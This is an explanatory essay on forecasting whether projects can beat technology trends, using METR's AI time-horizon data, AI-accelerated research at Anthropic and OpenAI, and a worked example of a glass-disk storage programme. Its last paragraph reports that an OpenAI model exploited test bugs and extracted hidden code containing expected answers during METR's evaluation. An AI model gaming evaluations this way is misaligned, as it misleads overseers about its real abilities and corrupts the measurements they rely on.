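Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies can increase training compute faster than that for a while by using a larger share of their chips for training or by training for longer, but eventually it can grow no faster than the stock of chips.

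Becker has worked with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin on a simple model of such a slowdown. They assume that all software progress depends on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the model, slower compute growth therefore slows software progress too, which can cause substantial delays. Becker thinks the assumption may be too strong. He also now suspects that AI will reach remarkable abilities before any slowdown takes effect.

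The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether software progress slows along with compute. If growth in compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, its log growth falls by 43%. If software slows in proportion, the index rises by eight points a year instead of 14, and METR's horizon doubles every 230 days instead of every 131. If software continues to improve tenfold a year, the index rises by about 11.5 points a year and the horizon doubles every 160 days.

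If compute grew more slowly, a project could lead its rivals by the same number of years with a smaller multiple of their compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a two-year lead would require only 6.3 times as much compute as rivals have. The extra compute would be hard to get, though, because a shortage of chips is one of the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A company could also gain a lead by making its researchers more productive. Anthropic allowed METR to study this for 11 weeks in 2026. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI but called that figure very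 uncertain.

If a rival had stayed at the old pace, Anthropic would have gained about 11 months on it in a year without any unusual increase in compute. But other companies also use AI for research, so much of the gain may speed up the overall trend rather than put one company ahead.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 1.9. METR's own broader range is 1.3 to 3, the tests cover work that is easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's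 research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The public record is less clear. On 5 November, the day METR published its assessment, Epoch still described progress since September 2024 as a straight line of 14 points a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the acceleration seriously, accepts that public models alone could support a different account, in which progress stepped up once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make this account hard to maintain.

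Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, up from about 6 times a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. If the answers were accurate, AI multiplied the company's labour by 6 to 12 but its pace by only 1.7 (AI's share of the speed-up), which would imply a λ between 0.2 and 0.3. Either employees greatly overestimate the help they get, or most of it is lost because they still have to wait for chips and experiments.

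OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports figures on real research tasks instead of benchmarks. The estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose as follows between March and October 2026.

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours METR had estimated in February for Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks, though the growth rate is similar, with one doubling every five months. At 80% reliability, the same curves give 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so the horizon would take about a year and a half to double. The 50% and 80% estimates both extrapolate a long way from four percentages.

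Different success thresholds help explain a sharp disagreement. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than benchmarks and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. He relies on OpenAI's horizon at 80% success, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. At the lower threshold of 50%, the trend looks familiar. Reliability matters more if nobody checks the work, but 50% may be enough if a researcher can quickly discard the failures.

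The gains also vary by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes less than three months to make up for a cut of that size.

If each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, automated research can keep speeding up on the same chips, because the AIs doing it run on the software they improve. If efficiency less than doubles, the process slows down unless they get more chips. Gradient Updates finds estimates on both sides of this threshold. It adds that software progress would depend on compute if improvements work only at large scale, though the evidence for this comes from small experiments.

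METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, which changed several times during the study. Narayanan had said his views would change substantially if AI systems took on the work of team leaders inside AI companies. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI still relied on people to direct the research, and AI mostly assisted them.

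## How to forecast a project that plans to beat the trend

Suppose a national archive wants to store its records on glass disks that last for centuries. Storing a terabyte this way costs $100, and the cost has halved every two years for 20 years, with yearly shocks of about 0.15 in its logarithm. The archive plans a crash programme to get three years ahead of the trend five years from now. These figures are invented, but a forecaster could treat a real project the same way.

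### From a plan to years ahead

The forecaster first needs a measure that matters to the user. For the archive, that is the full cost of storing and retrieving a terabyte, including glass, writing and reading. Density alone is not enough, because a disk that holds four times as much is little help if it takes four times as long to write. Single features have also jumped ahead of their trends more often than overall performance has, so a forecast based on density would probably be too optimistic.

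The choice can change the answer a lot. METR (2026) reports that its time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on clicking through office programs. For a similar reason, Naam wants forecasters to use data from real work.

The next step is to convert the plan into years of progress. On trend, a terabyte will cost $17.70 in five years. To be three years ahead by then, the archive must make eight years of progress in five and bring the cost down to $6.25. The trend cost is 2.83 times that, a difference of 1.04 in natural logarithms.

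A lead also has to be larger than the error in the measurements. METR's error bars have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. Modelling choices can have a smaller effect. According to METR (2026), leaving out the effect of tasks longer than eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%, or three to four weeks of progress. Fithian also notes that for 29% of tasks, METR used an expert's estimate of how long people would take.

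### Could ordinary progress get there by luck?

If costs follow a random walk, the standard deviation of a five-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes is

0.15 × √(5 + 5²/20) = 0.375

or about 13 months of progress. The plan is 1.04/0.375, or 2.8 standard deviations, ahead of the forecast. With normal shocks, an industry on its usual budget would get that far about once in 360 tries.

This chance is too low, because the forecaster has only 20 years of data to estimate the size of the shocks from. Using a Student distribution to account for that raises the chance to about 1 in 165. Autocorrelation raises it further. If shocks carry over to the next year as strongly as in Farmer and Lafond's data (θ = 0.63), the standard deviation grows to 0.49.

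| Assumptions about ordinary progress | Chance of reaching $6.25 in five years |
|---|---|
| Independent normal shocks of known size | 1 in 360 |
| Size of shocks estimated from 20 years | 1 in 165 |
| Same, and shocks carry over | 1 in 42 |
| Same, and the growth rate may change | 1 in 27 |

Fat tails make very large shocks more common, but they matter less than one might expect. Farmer and Lafond simulated shocks from Student distributions with three and seven degrees of freedom and found that they increased forecast errors mostly at short horizons. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, a single shock of 1.04 would occur about once every 1,600 years, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to the archive's chances over five years.

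Rare breakthroughs are harder to allow for. If each year had a 1% chance of a three-year jump, a five-year period would contain one about 5% of the time, a higher probability than any row of the table gives. But 82% of 20-year histories would show no such jump, so the archive's own data can't rule out that rate. A forecaster has to use the record of jumps in other technologies, though most counts cover much larger jumps than this.

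The last row of the table allows for a change in the growth rate. For trends that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it changes within the next s years is

s/(T + s)

For the archive this is 5/25, or 20%. Suppose half of such changes shorten the halving time to 18 months and half lengthen it to three years, starting now. Ordinary progress would have an 18% chance of reaching $6.25 at the faster rate and almost none at the slower rate. Averaged over all the cases, including no change, the chance is 1 in 27. But if the whole industry speeds up, a cost of $6.25 will put the archive only one year ahead of the new trend.

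A forecast from Lindy's law depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. For AI, Astral Codex Ten counts seven years from 2019 and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. Counting from the trend's bend in 2024 raises that chance to about 50%.

### What the money can buy

The archive therefore can't count on luck, and the forecaster has to ask what extra money would change. The archive can easily buy more lasers and laboratories, but it may not be able to shorten the experiments. If engineers must age each new disk in an oven for six months before they can choose the next design, they can complete ten rounds in five years, but eight years of progress normally takes 16 rounds. The plan works only if they can cut each round to less than four months or learn as much from fewer rounds.

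People may also be scarce. If only 400 specialists can do the work and training another takes six years, a bigger budget will mostly raise their pay, as may have happened in American medical research. A forecaster can test each input by asking its suppliers how long they would need to double the supply. If they would need longer than the project will last, the input may run short.

To estimate the cost, suppose the industry spends $1 billion a year on research into these disks, growing by about 10% a year. It will spend $6.5 billion over five years and $12.3 billion over eight. Earlier studies suggest time-cost elasticities of 1 to 2, so doing eight years' work in five would cost 1.6 to 2.6 times the $12.3 billion, or $20 billion to $31 billion. The industry will spend $6.5 billion of that anyway, so if the archive can use everybody else's results, it has to add $13 billion to $25 billion.

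Say it has $15 billion. At an elasticity of 1, that should buy a lead of 3.3 years, and at an elasticity of 2, a lead of 2.2 years. The larger budget moves the centre of the forecast, but it also makes the forecast less certain. In the model of Lafond and colleagues, with research in place of production, the squared error is proportional to

τ + (future growth in experience)²/(sum of squared past yearly growth)

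where growth is in logarithms. Twenty years of growth at 0.1 a year make the denominator 0.2. Five ordinary years add 0.5 to the logarithm of cumulative research, so the second term is 0.25/0.2, or 1.25. A programme that packs in eight years' worth adds 0.8, and the term rises to 3.2. The forecaster is stretching a relation estimated from small, steady changes, so any mistake in it counts for more. With shocks that carry over, the standard deviation rises from 0.49 to about 0.55.

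The forecast also assumes that research really causes the fall in cost. If the oven tests set the pace, extra research will do nothing. That leaves three cases:

| What governs progress | Expected lead from $15 billion | Chance of a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Research, with an elasticity of 1 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Research, with an elasticity of 2 | 2.2 years | 30% |
| Something money can't speed up | None | 4% |

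A forecaster with no reason to prefer one case would give the plan about a 30% chance. The weights on the cases matter more than any refinement of the error formula. A forecaster who was sure that the oven tests were the bottleneck should lower the chance to 4%, however large the budget.

### How ambitious projects overrun

All of this assumes the programme gets what it expects for its $15 billion, which large projects seldom do. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg blames planners' excessive optimism and, sometimes, "strategic misrepresentation", which means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. Both also affect which projects go ahead, because a project with badly underestimated costs looks better on paper than an honestly planned rival.

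Flyvbjerg recommends reference-class forecasting, which the American Planning Association endorsed in 2005. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how far each one missed its estimates, and uses those misses to correct the new plan. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues based their case on 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Other kinds of project can overrun by more. According to a case study that a university submitted to REF, Britain's assessment of university research, every Olympic Games has gone over budget, by an average of 156% after inflation. At that average, a $15 billion budget would become a $38 billion bill. The university wrote the case study to show the value of its own research, so it isn't an independent review.

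Suppose the forecaster finds 20 earlier government technology projects, and the median one cost 40% more than planned. If the archive overruns by the same proportion, its $15 billion will buy what it expected to get for $10.7 billion. Its expected lead falls to 2.6 years at an elasticity of 1 and 1.7 years at an elasticity of 2, and the overall chance of success falls from about 30% to 22%. Elasticities based on managers' estimates probably don't include overruns, but those based on the actual costs of hurried projects may already include some, in which case the forecaster should make a smaller correction.

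Delay does more damage than overspending. If the programme reaches $6.25 after seven years instead of five, it will be only one year ahead of the trend. A three-year delay, or 60%, would eliminate the lead, even though the engineers had reached the promised $6.25.

Peter Love disputes Flyvbjerg's explanation, saying that Flyvbjerg has "fooled many people" into blaming delusion or deception, as Forster (2018) reports in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. Flyvbjerg answered that research shows his method works. Others attribute overruns to complexity or to clients who change what they want after the first estimate. The cause matters less to a forecaster than to someone trying to prevent overruns, because a correction based on past projects covers overruns whatever their cause, including the possibility that the archive may change what it wants.

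The choice of comparison is a bigger weakness. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity, applicability and limits. A forecaster can compare a new railway with many others, but very few programmes resemble one meant to put an industry three years ahead. The forecaster might compare the archive with Apollo, failed energy programmes or ordinary government computer projects, and get a different correction each time. If sensible comparisons give very different corrections, the forecast should have a wide range.

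The forecaster should consider the details of this project only at this point. Suppose that after two years the archive has a working prototype, and that half of the projects that succeed have one by that stage, compared with a tenth of those that fail. A prototype is five times as likely if the project is going to succeed, so the odds of success rise fivefold, from 22:78 to 110:78, or a chance of nearly 60%. An enthusiastic director should barely change the forecast, because failed projects usually had one too.

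### Treating the trend as a ceiling

A forecaster can also be too sceptical. The trend shows what an industry achieved with the money and methods it had, and more may be possible. Chip makers, for example, moved from a three-year cycle to a two-year one.

Many forecasters go further and expect a trend to flatten soon. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart of solar forecasts compiled by A.E. Hoekstra. In successive editions of its annual World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency forecast that the amount of solar power installed each year would level off, but it kept growing. The United Nations made the same mistake with falling birth rates, repeatedly forecasting that the decline would slow sooner than it did.

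In 2015, Farmer and Lafond compared another of the agency's solar forecasts with the trend. The forecast, an optimistic "high renewable" scenario, had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, while a straight extrapolation of the trend had solar supplying 20% of all energy by 2027. The extrapolation has turned out far too high, since solar still supplies well under 20% of electricity, which is only part of all energy. Farmer and Lafond gave no error bars for it and warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. The agency's record is therefore a good reason not to assume that growth is about to stop, but it doesn't justify extending every exponential for a decade.

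AI provides a more recent example. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a levelling-off curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve was

h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. A curve of this shape, called a sigmoid, grows almost exponentially at first and is steepest when it reaches half of its ceiling. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes that April, so the ceiling was roughly four hours.

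The curve was soon badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out, and even the low end of METR's wide interval was above the ceiling.

The sigmoid had fitted the past much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But it had three parameters instead of two, and Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 20% error on a three-hour horizon counts about 2,000 times as much as a 20% error on a four-minute one. The last few models therefore determined the curve, and a few points can by chance look as if they are levelling off.

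Astral Codex Ten treats the paper as a failed prediction, which is a little unfair. Ge and colleagues said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast, admitted they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and called continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show that the data could support either view.

They also modeled an AI system's horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for its basic abilities and one for reasoning. They estimated that basic abilities had passed their steepest point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. In this model, growth can stay roughly exponential as long as new technologies take over from old ones, so the forecaster has to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming. According to Newsroom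 America, no general plateau had appeared by November, since some abilities were still improving exponentially on METR's longer tasks.

### When to abandon the trend

A couple of surprising years are not enough to show that the growth rate has changed. Suppose the archive's costs beat the forecast by 0.3 in logarithms, twice the usual shock. If shocks carry over with θ = 0.63, the forecaster should expect the next year to beat the old trend by about 0.19. A second year at 0.3 is then hardly surprising, but a third is much better evidence of a change. Early estimates of a new rate also depend on few data points. Infobae reports that a document on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the company's speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

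A known limit is a better reason to expect a trend to flatten than a feeling that it has gone on too long. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of aircraft speed, where an engineer could have worked out roughly how fast the last type of engine could go, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay for the next type. For the archive, adding up the costs may be enough to find a limit. Suppose $5 of the $100 goes on glass that won't get any cheaper. To reach a total of $6.25 in five years, the cost of everything else has to fall from $95 to $1.25. That makes it 76 times cheaper, not 16 times, and the old trend is no longer a good guide to how hard that is.

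The forecaster should also stop relying on the trend if the inputs that drove it stop growing. If research spending on the disks has risen by 10% a year and the industry suddenly freezes its budgets, the forecaster should expect slower progress, because the past trend depended on that growth. A new approach that improves faster than the old one is a reason to expect faster progress. It may still be behind, as rockets once were in crossing the Atlantic, but its rate of improvement shows roughly when it will overtake the old one.

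Sometimes the measure fails. METR (2026) began to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. If METR counted such runs as successes, the horizon would reflect skill at finding loopholes as well as at software. A forecaster in that position needs a different measure, even if the pace of progress has not changed.
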